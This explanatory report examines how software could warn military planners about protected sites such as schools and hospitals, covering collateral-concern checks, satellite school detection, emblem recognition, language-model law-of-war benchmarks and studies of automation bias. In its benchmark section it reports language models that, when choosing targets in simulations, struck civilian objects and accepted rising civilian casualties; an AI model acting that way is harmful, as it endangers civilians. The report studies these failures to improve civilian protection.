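Palantir's Collateral Concern Check looks up listed places within a circle around a proposed target. The company's technical documentation page *Collateral Concerns* describes such checks as a deliberate step before anyone approves an operation. Each list is a collection of places and can have guidance attached, according to Palantir's *Collateral Concern List*. Palantir's *Collateral Concern Candidate* explains that one place can belong to several lists, so a clinic could be on both the no-strike list and an aid group's list.

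Customers choose the search radius and every data set except the no-strike list. Two commands with the same software could therefore get different answers about the same building if one searches four data sets within 500 meters of it and the other searches one data set within 50 meters. A record that staff ran the check is of little use unless it also shows the settings.

How the data set stores each place also matters. Palantir's *Geometry-Based Collateral Concern Candidate* distinguishes places stored as shapes from places stored as single points. Suppose a school's grounds are 200 meters long, and the data set records the school as a point at the front gate. If the target is 30 meters beyond the classrooms at the far end, a search within 100 meters of the target will miss the school. The search would find the school if it were stored as an outline.

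Badly placed map points are common. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu, 2024) examined school records from 10 African countries for UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It found coordinates at outer gates, on the nearest road, or in the middle of an administrative district, and a considerable number were several hundred meters from the school. A larger radius would catch more of these schools, but doubling the radius quadruples the area. In a city, the operator would soon get a match for almost every target.

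Maven's map also depends on what somebody has listed. It outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, but a building without an outline may be a protected site that nobody has listed.

### Checking public maps

Software can check a target against public maps, business listings and government school registers. The military didn't write these sources, so they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. This check would probably have flagged the school at Minab, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

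Software would work less well where records are poor. Tingzon and colleagues report that their government partners estimate about 20 percent of school locations are missing from Senegal's official data. In Kenya, only about 7,000 of an estimated 33,000 schools had GPS coordinates. The unmapped schools are often in rural and remote areas. American analysts also start their no-strike lists with the big cities, so a village school may be missing from both the official data and the no-strike list.

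Combined maps need cleaning. The UNICEF team drew a 150-meter buffer around each recorded school, treated overlapping buffers as the same school, and deleted points with no buildings nearby. They then looked at every satellite image and removed those where they couldn't see a school or couldn't tell it from the buildings around it. That makes sense for training a model, which learns badly from wrong examples. A warning tool should probably keep the doubtful entries and label them as doubtful, because a wrong entry wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missing one could do much more harm.

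Some public maps let anyone edit them, including an enemy who wants to label a headquarters as a kindergarten. If a target matches a protected site on a map, that is a reason to check the building, but it doesn't prove what the building is.

### Comparing and classifying images

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of CNA, an American research organization, proposed several warnings that software could draw from images. They suggested comparing the images behind a damage estimate with newer ones taken for the strike. Extra cars beside a building, for example, could mean that more people are inside than planners expected. They also suggested alerts for when people walk into the target area and when a tracking system has mistaken a civilian vehicle for the one it was following.

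Software that compares two images detects changes between them, so it can miss a school that appears in both. At Minab, the fence was up by 2016 and the play area was visible by 2017. If software had compared an image from 2019 with one from 2026, the school would have been in both, and the software might have reported only the new walls around the clinic. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare the new image with one from before the conversion, or with the database entry to check whether the building looked like part of a naval base.

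That second comparison requires software that can recognize a school from above. Most of the public work on this has a peaceful purpose. UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union need to find the world's schools because they want to connect every one to the internet by 2030.

Tingzon and colleagues trained their models on satellite images that each covered 300 by 300 meters, at 60 centimeters per pixel. Each model estimates the probability that an image contains a school. Averaging the probabilities from three kinds of neural network gave the best results. The team then located the school approximately by finding the pixels that contributed most to the prediction.

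They scored the models on precision, the share of flagged images that really contain a school, and recall, the share of schools that the model finds. Adjusting a model to improve one usually worsens the other, so the team used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold for flagging an image. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on their test, because a third of the images contained schools. Their best models scored above 0.96 in all 10 countries.

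This is a strong result on a harder test than earlier ones. Previous researchers had often taken their non-school images from forests, deserts and water, which are easy to tell from schools. The UNICEF team used hospitals, churches, hotels, offices and random populated places. But few of those are likely to be barracks, which, like many schools, often have long buildings around an open yard. The score therefore doesn't show how well the models would separate schools from military bases, the distinction that matters most for targeting.

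The models did no better in cities than in the countryside, and sometimes slightly worse, probably because cities have more hospitals, mosques and government buildings that resemble schools. Some of these errors are harmless in a targeting tool, because a warning is still justified if the tool mistakes a hospital for a school.

A model trained in one country tended to work in neighboring countries but less well farther away. Models trained on few schools, such as Botswana's, did poorly in other countries, and only a model trained on all 10 countries did well in all of them. A force that wanted to find Iranian schools would need examples from Iran or somewhere similar, ideally before the war.

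More recent work tries to reduce the number of local examples needed. Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Signal from Space*, adapted existing detectors to Lesotho with little labeled data and report strong performance there from images alone. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar approach that ends with training on a small set of carefully hand-labeled images. It also reports that earlier methods often fell short of practical use because they located schools too imprecisely or needed too much manual labeling. An error of 100 meters matters little to an internet provider, but in targeting it could place a school on the wrong side of a military base's fence.

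In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Critics of military image recognition often quote these figures, but they are poor evidence about Maven today because the tests used much older software. The tests also covered tanks, not schools. They do show that accuracy can halve when the weather changes, which is a good reason to ask under what conditions newer figures were measured.

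### Recognizing emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical units and others that the Geneva Conventions protect. They are designed to stand out, and ordinary software can find them in a clear picture. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard object detector on video of a mobile military hospital. The program drew boxes around tents, trucks and red crosses. When the box around a cross lay inside the box around a tent, the program could infer that the cross was on the tent. This was a demonstration, and the team gave no error rates.

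An Australian company sells a more developed version, Athena AI, which examines camera footage for protected symbols, civilians, and people who are injured or surrendering, and alerts the operator that they may not be attacked. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for it, which the team reviews every six months. Stephen Bornstein, who runs the company, told Bradley (*Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, 2021) that the software also checks one neural network's output against another's.

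Athena AI's *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a company information sheet, lists Australian Army headquarters and the army's combat engineers as customers, and mentions independent reviews by Australia's defense science agency and Deakin University. Lewis and Ilachinski write that Australian forces found the software's recognition of protected symbols useful in field experiments. But neither the company's sheet nor the paper by Roberson and colleagues reports how often Athena misses a red cross or detects one that isn't there. Checking one network against another is sensible, though both may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same images. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that software of this type labels only the kinds of object in its library. An unfamiliar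 aid group's logo would therefore get no label.

Even perfect emblem recognition would miss many protected sites. Most schools don't display an emblem, and doctors may work in tents or borrowed buildings without markings. Devitt and colleagues note that darkness, dust and cloud can hide an emblem, and that a red cross may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared camera, which shows heat instead of color. Emblem recognition could still save lives in some cases. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition hit hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent.

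An emblem can also mislead. The law prohibits improper use, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals* explains, but some fighters will still paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a properly marked site may have lost its protection. They recommend the alert as a backup to catch markings that people have overlooked, and leave people to decide whether the site is protected.

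*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from the German armed forces, proposes adding emblems that sensors can detect from far away. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, and an approaching weapon would locate the signal's source and check a database for a protected site registered there. The weapon would then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and break off the attack if the tag replied. If any step failed, a person could decide.

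This would work at night, but it requires new equipment on both hospitals and weapons. It also requires a connection to the database, and the gunship at Kunduz had lost its data link. An enemy could misuse the new emblem too, so the proposal includes encrypting and authenticating the signals. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) keeps both measures in a later version of the proposal. A hospital might also hesitate to broadcast its position to forces that attack hospitals on purpose.

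### Reading reports and social media

Some protected sites have no distinctive appearance. If displaced families move into a warehouse, it still looks like a warehouse from above, and the only evidence may be an aid worker's report or a video on social media. In June 2025, Palantir demonstrated an optional AI feature meant for such material. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, later checks for collateral concerns can include the findings that users confirm.

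A language model suits this job because it can read thousands of documents in several languages. It has to find a passage about a school or shelter, work out which building the passage means, establish the date, and pass this to an analyst. It can make mistakes at each step. Two villages may have the same name, or a report may describe a school that closed in 2015. Just Security warns that generative AI sometimes invents information or citations. The tool should therefore display the original passage next to its summary, so the analyst can check the summary in a few seconds.

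Repetition can also mislead a tool, since fifty posts about a clinic may all be copies of one mistaken post. Devitt and colleagues describe a method called TIDY, which groups similar sources and gives less weight to those that have been unreliable before. The grouping keeps related accounts from being counted as independent sources. A targeting tool needs something similar because both sides in a war have reasons to post false reports.

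### What language models know about the law of war

Several research teams have tested language models on the law of war. Their results don't show whether a model can detect a school in the data, because a model can answer a legal question correctly without that ability.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' legal and ethical knowledge. Language models turned rules from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement, and military ethics regulations into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The 21 models tested had average scores between 81.1 and 95.4 percent, where guessing among three options would give about 33 percent. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. The models did better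 at identifying facts stated in a scenario than at weighing values or resolving ambiguity.

These are good scores, and newer models would probably do better. But in the question about 15 civilians, the model is given that number, whereas in a real operation, finding out that there are civilians is often the hard part. Johns and colleagues say that the benchmark leaves out sensor uncertainty and deception.

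Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to practical decisions in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Some scenarios involve human shields, cultural sites, or military objectives next to protected facilities. They scored separately whether a model mentioned the relevant legal limit and whether its recommendation obeyed it. Separate scores are useful for assessing a warning tool, which must at least mention the limit.

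The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models meant for portable devices broke it in nearly 70 percent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the team imitated missing intelligence by removing details from the scenarios, in steps from 20 to 80 percent. Asking models to write out their reasoning reduced violations. A force that wants a language model on a soldier's tablet should therefore test the small model it will use rather than rely on a larger model's score.

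*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models that chose targets themselves, running 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average number of simulated civilian casualties the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

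This is a reason not to let those models pick targets, though all three are now old. It is weak evidence about whether they could warn a person. The models chose from a catalog of actions, so they failed in which attacks they chose, not by mistaking a school for a barracks.

None of these three benchmarks tests whether a model can use an old database entry, a recent image and a local news report to recognize that a building might be a school. Such a test would not be hard to build. Researchers could collect examples of former military buildings that have become schools or clinics, mix them with bases still in use, and count how many of each the model flags.

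### Why most warnings may be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false warnings if few targets are protected. Suppose staff nominate 1,000 targets, 10 of which are protected sites, and a check catches 90 percent of the protected sites but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. It will flag 9 protected sites and about 50 legitimate targets, and miss one protected site. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags, or about 15 percent, will be right.

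The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = (protected sites × catch rate) ÷ (protected sites × catch rate + other targets × false-flag rate)

Now suppose the designers set the check to flag fewer sites, so that it catches 70 percent of protected sites and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest.

| | Sensitive check | Cautious check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 1% |
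| Protected sites flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Legitimate targets flagged | About 50 | About 10 |
| Protected sites missed | 1 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 15% | About 41% |
| Chance that an unflagged target is protected | About 0.1% | About 0.3% |

The cautious check looks better to the people who answer its warnings, but it misses two more protected sites. The sensitive check finds those two but raises about 40 more false flags. If each takes half an hour to clear, that is 20 hours of work, or 10 hours for each additional school or hospital found. For planned strikes this seems clearly worth it, unless the false flags lead to alert fatigue.

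Test scores can also mislead, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many targets are protected. On a test like UNICEF's, where a third of the images contain schools, about 90 percent of the sensitive check's flags would be correct. With the same error rates, 15 percent would be correct if one target in 100 were protected, and less than 2 percent if one in 1,000 were. A buyer should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately, then calculate how many flags would be correct given the share of protected sites the force expects among its targets.

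### When a check repeats the original mistake

The calculation assumes that the check would catch 90 percent of the protected sites among the targets. Those sites are probably harder to catch than average. Staff have normally already compared the targets with the no-strike list and removed the schools they found, so the schools that remain are mostly those that the list lacks or the database misclassifies. A program that reads the same records might find 90 percent of all the schools in a country and still find none of these.

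An independent source is much more useful. Two cautious checks might each catch 70 percent of protected sites and wrongly flag 1 percent of other targets. If their errors are independent, counting a flag from either one catches 91 percent of the protected sites and wrongly flags about 2 percent of the rest. In the example, that is 9 correct flags and about 20 false ones, so nearly a third of the flags are correct. The pair finds about as many protected sites as the sensitive check, with fewer than half the false alarms. But if both checks rely on the same database, the second may add nothing.

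It can be hard to tell whether sources are independent. A commercial map and a government register may look like two sources when one copied the other. It would help if the tool showed where each piece of evidence came from and when somebody last confirmed it.

### Sites that change their use

A detector can at best show what a building looks like or what people have written about it. Legal protection also depends on what is happening there now. If soldiers took over a school last week, it would probably still look like a school in a satellite image. If they have since left and the pupils are back, a report of the takeover would be out of date, even if it was accurate when written.

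The software can help by reporting dated evidence instead of a verdict. "School on two public maps; children seen in the yard nine days ago; no military vehicles in the last four images" lets a commander weigh the evidence and see what is missing. The label "protected, 87 percent" would be less useful, because the number might refer to the shape of the building, the reliability of a map, or the chance that soldiers are inside. A verdict is even riskier for hospitals, because guards with light weapons don't remove a hospital's protection, and a program that treats every armed man as a sign of military use would misclassify a guarded hospital.

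### Should the Pentagon require an emblem test?

The Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers or protected emblems, according to a Just Security article. The article proposes pass/fail tests, which an algorithm would pass if it doesn't recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that a system has been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The Red Cross would help set standards for training data.

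The argument for training software to recognize protected sites is that it learns from examples, and military training data consists largely of combat and lawful targets. Such software can mistake aid groups for military forces because they drive in convoys, sometimes in armored vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds, and use a lot of radio equipment. Emblems are a sensible place to start because they are standardized and fairly easy to test. However, according to the article, enemies may misuse emblems or tamper with training data, and the many logos of aid groups are harder to cover.

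The proposal is good as a minimum, but its value would depend on how the tests are designed. Passing on clear daytime photographs would prove little about whether a system can recognize a hospital at night in infrared. The number of trials also matters, because a system that recognizes 300 emblems in a row could still plausibly have a miss rate as high as 1 percent. The tests should also include legitimate targets without emblems, since a program that never recommends anything would otherwise pass.

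Another weakness is that the test covers only the targets an algorithm recommends. The Minab site probably came from an old target list, so an algorithm could have passed the test without ever checking that site. A better test would require a visible flag, with the image attached, whenever an emblem appears at a proposed target, whoever proposed it. This would also handle misuse of the emblem better, because a person could investigate a suspicious red cross. Whether a weapon or tool should also refuse such targets is a separate question.

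An emblem test would also have helped little at Minab or Kunduz, where there was either no emblem to detect or none that showed up well at night. The World Central Kitchen convoy carried markings, but a test would have been relevant there only if it included the charity's logo.

Some bills in the US Senate would require broader tests. According to Just Security, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would have the military test systems in settings with a realistic civilian presence, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained people. Slotkin's standard makes sense for software that replaces an analyst's judgment, but it could be too strict for a warning tool. A tool that finds fewer schools than an analyst is still useful if it finds some that the analyst missed. A better test for a warning tool would give analysts targets that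 include a few misclassified schools and clinics, and measure how many they catch with and without the tool.

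## Do people act on a machine's warnings?

A flag protects a school only if someone takes it seriously. People sometimes follow a machine too readily (automation bias) and sometimes reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). After enough false or trivial warnings, they may also stop noticing new ones (alert fatigue).

Most experiments have tested machines that recommend an answer or a target, and few have tested machines that warn. The difference matters because a habit such as deferring to the machine can endanger civilians when it recommends a target but protect them when it warns that a site may be protected.

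| Response | If the tool proposes targets | If the tool warns about them |
|---|---|---|
| Following it too readily | People approve a school that the tool has mistaken for a barracks | People drop valid targets after false flags, and treat unflagged ones as safe |
| Distrusting it | People look harder at each target, and reject some good ones | People strike a school despite a correct flag |
| Ceasing to notice | People approve targets in bulk | People close flags unread |

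Distrust of a machine's output has probably led to deaths before. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

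### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

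Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Switching shows that people relied on the advice, but the advice was often right, so these figures don't measure how often the AI misled them.

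In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each cadet learned to identify aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The cadet then completed five practice rounds with feedback and ten real rounds. In the real rounds, the cadet had 10 or 7 seconds per image, and some features were partly or completely hidden. The cadet answered, saw the recommendation, and then confirmed or changed the answer. In a control condition, the cadet was told only that the team could not be reached.

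To measure errors, the researchers used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

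The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI. The plausible range is about 15 to 21 percent for the public and 4 to 12 percent for the cadets, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. The effect of testing is encouraging for warning tools, because it suggests that soldiers would give more weight to a tool if they were told it had good test results.

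The high figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to what we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 is 1,560, and the same calculation for 236 cadets gives 524). If they did count every such round, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed, and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

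The main finding has limits too. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than chance, so the public had little reason to trust their own judgment. The cadets' error rate is based on only 20 mistakes. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but they didn't test cadets before and after training, and the academy may attract careful people. Naming an aircraft in ten seconds also has little in common with reviewing a folder on a building.

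### Experiments closer to a decision to strike

A much larger military experiment found distrust of an AI targeting tool. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real tool and published the results as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

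This is good news about tools that propose targets, but the implications for warnings are less clear. Officers who distrust a machine's proposals might also distrust its flags. But participants in this experiment became more cautious when many civilians were at risk. Flags are also meant to prompt caution, so the participants might have welcomed one.

Cadets in Australia largely ignored an AI's labels when deciding whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 81 of them short films in which a person appeared near friendly troops. Some films carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions, even when the researchers blurred the films for a second group.

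In the clear version of one of the experiment's films, shown with a wrong label on the screen, the researchers used a model to estimate that cadets had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance when the person produced an oddly shaped camera. About two-thirds of cadets would therefore have shot someone holding a camera. A correct label would apparently have done little to prevent this, since correct labels didn't significantly improve decisions.

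The cadets had reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. A field tool with a better record might keep more trust, but the Australian Army Research Centre took an earlier simulation to suggest that people may not consider a tool's data at all.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found almost the opposite among civilians in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. They then tried to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images. A robot gave a random opinion, and they decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell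 from an initial 72 percent to 54 percent.

Confidence may explain the difference. Holbrook's participants had seen each image for less than a second, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who didn't. The Australians had about 20 seconds and stayed confident even when they were wrong. A targeting officer with an approved folder labeled "barracks" is probably confident too, which suggests the greater danger is that the officer won't believe a flag that the building may be a school.

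Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who had first answered "enemy" reversed their answer more readily than those who had answered "ally". Heeding a warning about a protected site likewise means changing from striking to holding back, so people may accept such a warning more easily than a recommendation to kill.

Advice can also change how soldiers weigh lives against each other. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimize total deaths, 30 of the 62 moved toward that option. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The robot and the human had about the same influence.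 However, no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because they were asked again.

Attitude surveys are less informative, since people don't always behave as they expect to. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at two US war colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, served nonlethal purposes, and operated under some human control and international oversight.

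### When silence looks like clearance

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission. For a warning tool, errors of omission may matter more, because the tool won't flag most targets.

In a classic test, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. The gauges showed both groups everything they needed. Students with the computer missed about 40 percent of the problems it failed to flag, compared with about 3 percent of the same problems for students without it.

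A tool that finds schools could therefore leave a force finding fewer of them. The total depends on the tool and on the people using it:

Share of protected sites caught = (tool's catch rate × share of correct flags that people act on) + (tool's miss rate × share of missed sites that people find themselves)

Suppose analysts without a tool catch half of the schools that a database has misclassified, and they then get a tool that flags 70 percent of them. If they act on every correct flag and still check the other targets as carefully as before, they catch 85 percent (70 plus half of the remaining 30). If they stop checking unflagged targets, they catch 70 percent. If they also dismiss four in ten of the correct flags, they catch 42 percent, fewer than they caught without the tool.

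If only one to three in 1,000 unflagged targets are protected, as in these invented numbers, an analyst could check them for weeks and find nothing. Analysts would then have an understandable reason to stop checking, and a better tool makes them more likely to stop. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made more errors of this general kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

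When a tool raises no warning, it might help to show what it checked, such as "No match in three data sets; newest image 14 months old; no local school register available." An officer could then see that nobody had really checked the target. "No concerns found" in green letters would probably lead the officer to think somebody had.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals and control rooms

For decades, hospital software has warned doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations when they order drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts.

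An override can be right, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But a doctor who has dismissed 20 pointless alerts in a morning can easily dismiss one about a real allergy.

The evidence from aviation is more encouraging. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 alerts that two aircraft might come too close to each other. Around 45 percent were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers neglected the true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers were watching the same aircraft the computer was tracking and had often begun to separate them before the alert sounded, so the alert backed up their own attention.

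Targeting staff would probably face too many warnings, as hospital staff do. In the earlier example of a sensitive check, about 85 percent of flags were false, a much higher share than the controllers faced. Targeting staff also get worse feedback. A controller soon sees whether two aircraft were on course to collide, and a doctor may see the patient the next day, but an analyst who dismisses a flag may never learn what was in the building. Bad habits then go uncorrected, even though a single wrong override can kill a hundred children.

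Targeting has two advantages over medicine here. Planners usually know about a fixed target days in advance, while doctors often get an alert in the middle of seeing a patient. A force can also send its flags to a few specialists, who would not have to interrupt other work to answer them. Neither advantage helps much if commanders are in a hurry and bypass the alerts, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

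### How quickly did people review Lavender's targets?

The most disputed account of people acting on a machine's recommendations comes from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that analyzed data on Gaza's residents to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Wolf's summary of the report, Lavender rated most residents from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. An operator then checked only that the person was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. A second system, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when the target reached home, and an attack followed.

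Checking only that a target is male would catch a woman wrongly rated as a fighter but miss every civilian man wrongly rated as one. *Black Box Warfare* states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader quotes this passage on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*).

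The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) contested several parts of the report. Its statement, carried by Today in the Markets, described the system as a database that human analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. The IDF also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and collateral damage expected from each target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the IDF's description of such systems as "merely tools for analysts". Wolf notes that the facts remain in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

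It is unclear whether those individual assessments were independent of the software. According to the NZ Herald, two people said that software also produced the estimates of civilian harm in Gaza by analyzing drone footage and phone signals. The IDF says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict.

The 20-second figure, if it is right, seems to conflict with the distrust that Shereshevsky's team found, but their volunteers had no queue of targets and no commander waiting for the next one. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures can require its staff to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, whatever the staff think of it. Teaching operators about automation bias would then change little, because the problem would be the time and instructions they were given.

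Spending longer on each name would have been possible but would have required many more reviewers. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or a week's work for around 150 people.

### Which remedies have worked?

Designers can try to make people think before they accept or dismiss a machine's advice. The best tests of this come mainly from outside the military, and few measured how much time it added.

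**Asking for the person's judgment first.** *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs on 199 people, including one that made them decide before they saw the AI's advice. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Deciding first isn't enough on its own, since Holbrook's participants did that and still gave way more than half the time to a robot that gave random advice. It could also backfire with warnings, because an officer who has just typed "barracks" may defend that answer against a correct flag. It is probably safer to have one analyst describe the building from recent images before seeing either the database entry or the flag, which would take a few minutes per target.

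**Showing reasons and images.** In the Israeli experiment, more detail removed the preference for human intelligence, and the researchers report that it led to more thoughtful evaluations. But they measured willingness to approve strikes, and greater willingness is an improvement only if the targets are valid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a possible school, that means showing the dated image of the playground beside the old database entry. An officer can compare them in perhaps half a minute. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, so that the decision doesn't depend on which advice came last.

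**Requiring a written answer.** Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested a written-answer requirement on doctors in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. When a doctor prescribed an antibiotic that the patient probably didn't need, the software asked for a written justification, which went into the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record stated that there was no justification. Inappropriate prescribing fell from about 23 to 5 percent of visits. It also fell in the comparison group, from 24 to 13 percent, so the requirement itself accounted for about 7 percentage points of the drop. This requirement is close to a tool that contests a target. If 1,000 targets produce 59 flags and each answer takes two minutes, answering them all takes only about two hours. The benefit probably depends on someone reading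 the answers, since the doctors knew that colleagues could see theirs.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that ranked its alerts by severity with one that showed them all in the same way. Doctors accepted 29 percent of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10 percent at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense, because doctors who see fewer trivial alerts have more reason to read the rest. Ranking also takes users almost no time. But if a targeting tool ranks "old intelligence" as minor, users could miss the only sign that a barracks has become a school.

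**Assigning a second reviewer.** Breast cancer screening shows how to assign a second reviewer without reviewing everything twice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) ran a trial called MASAI with about 80,000 women. In the AI-supported group, an AI rated each scan's risk, and the scans with the highest risk went to two radiologists and most of the others to one. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.1 under the usual system, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the scans, so the trial can't show how much the second reader contributed.

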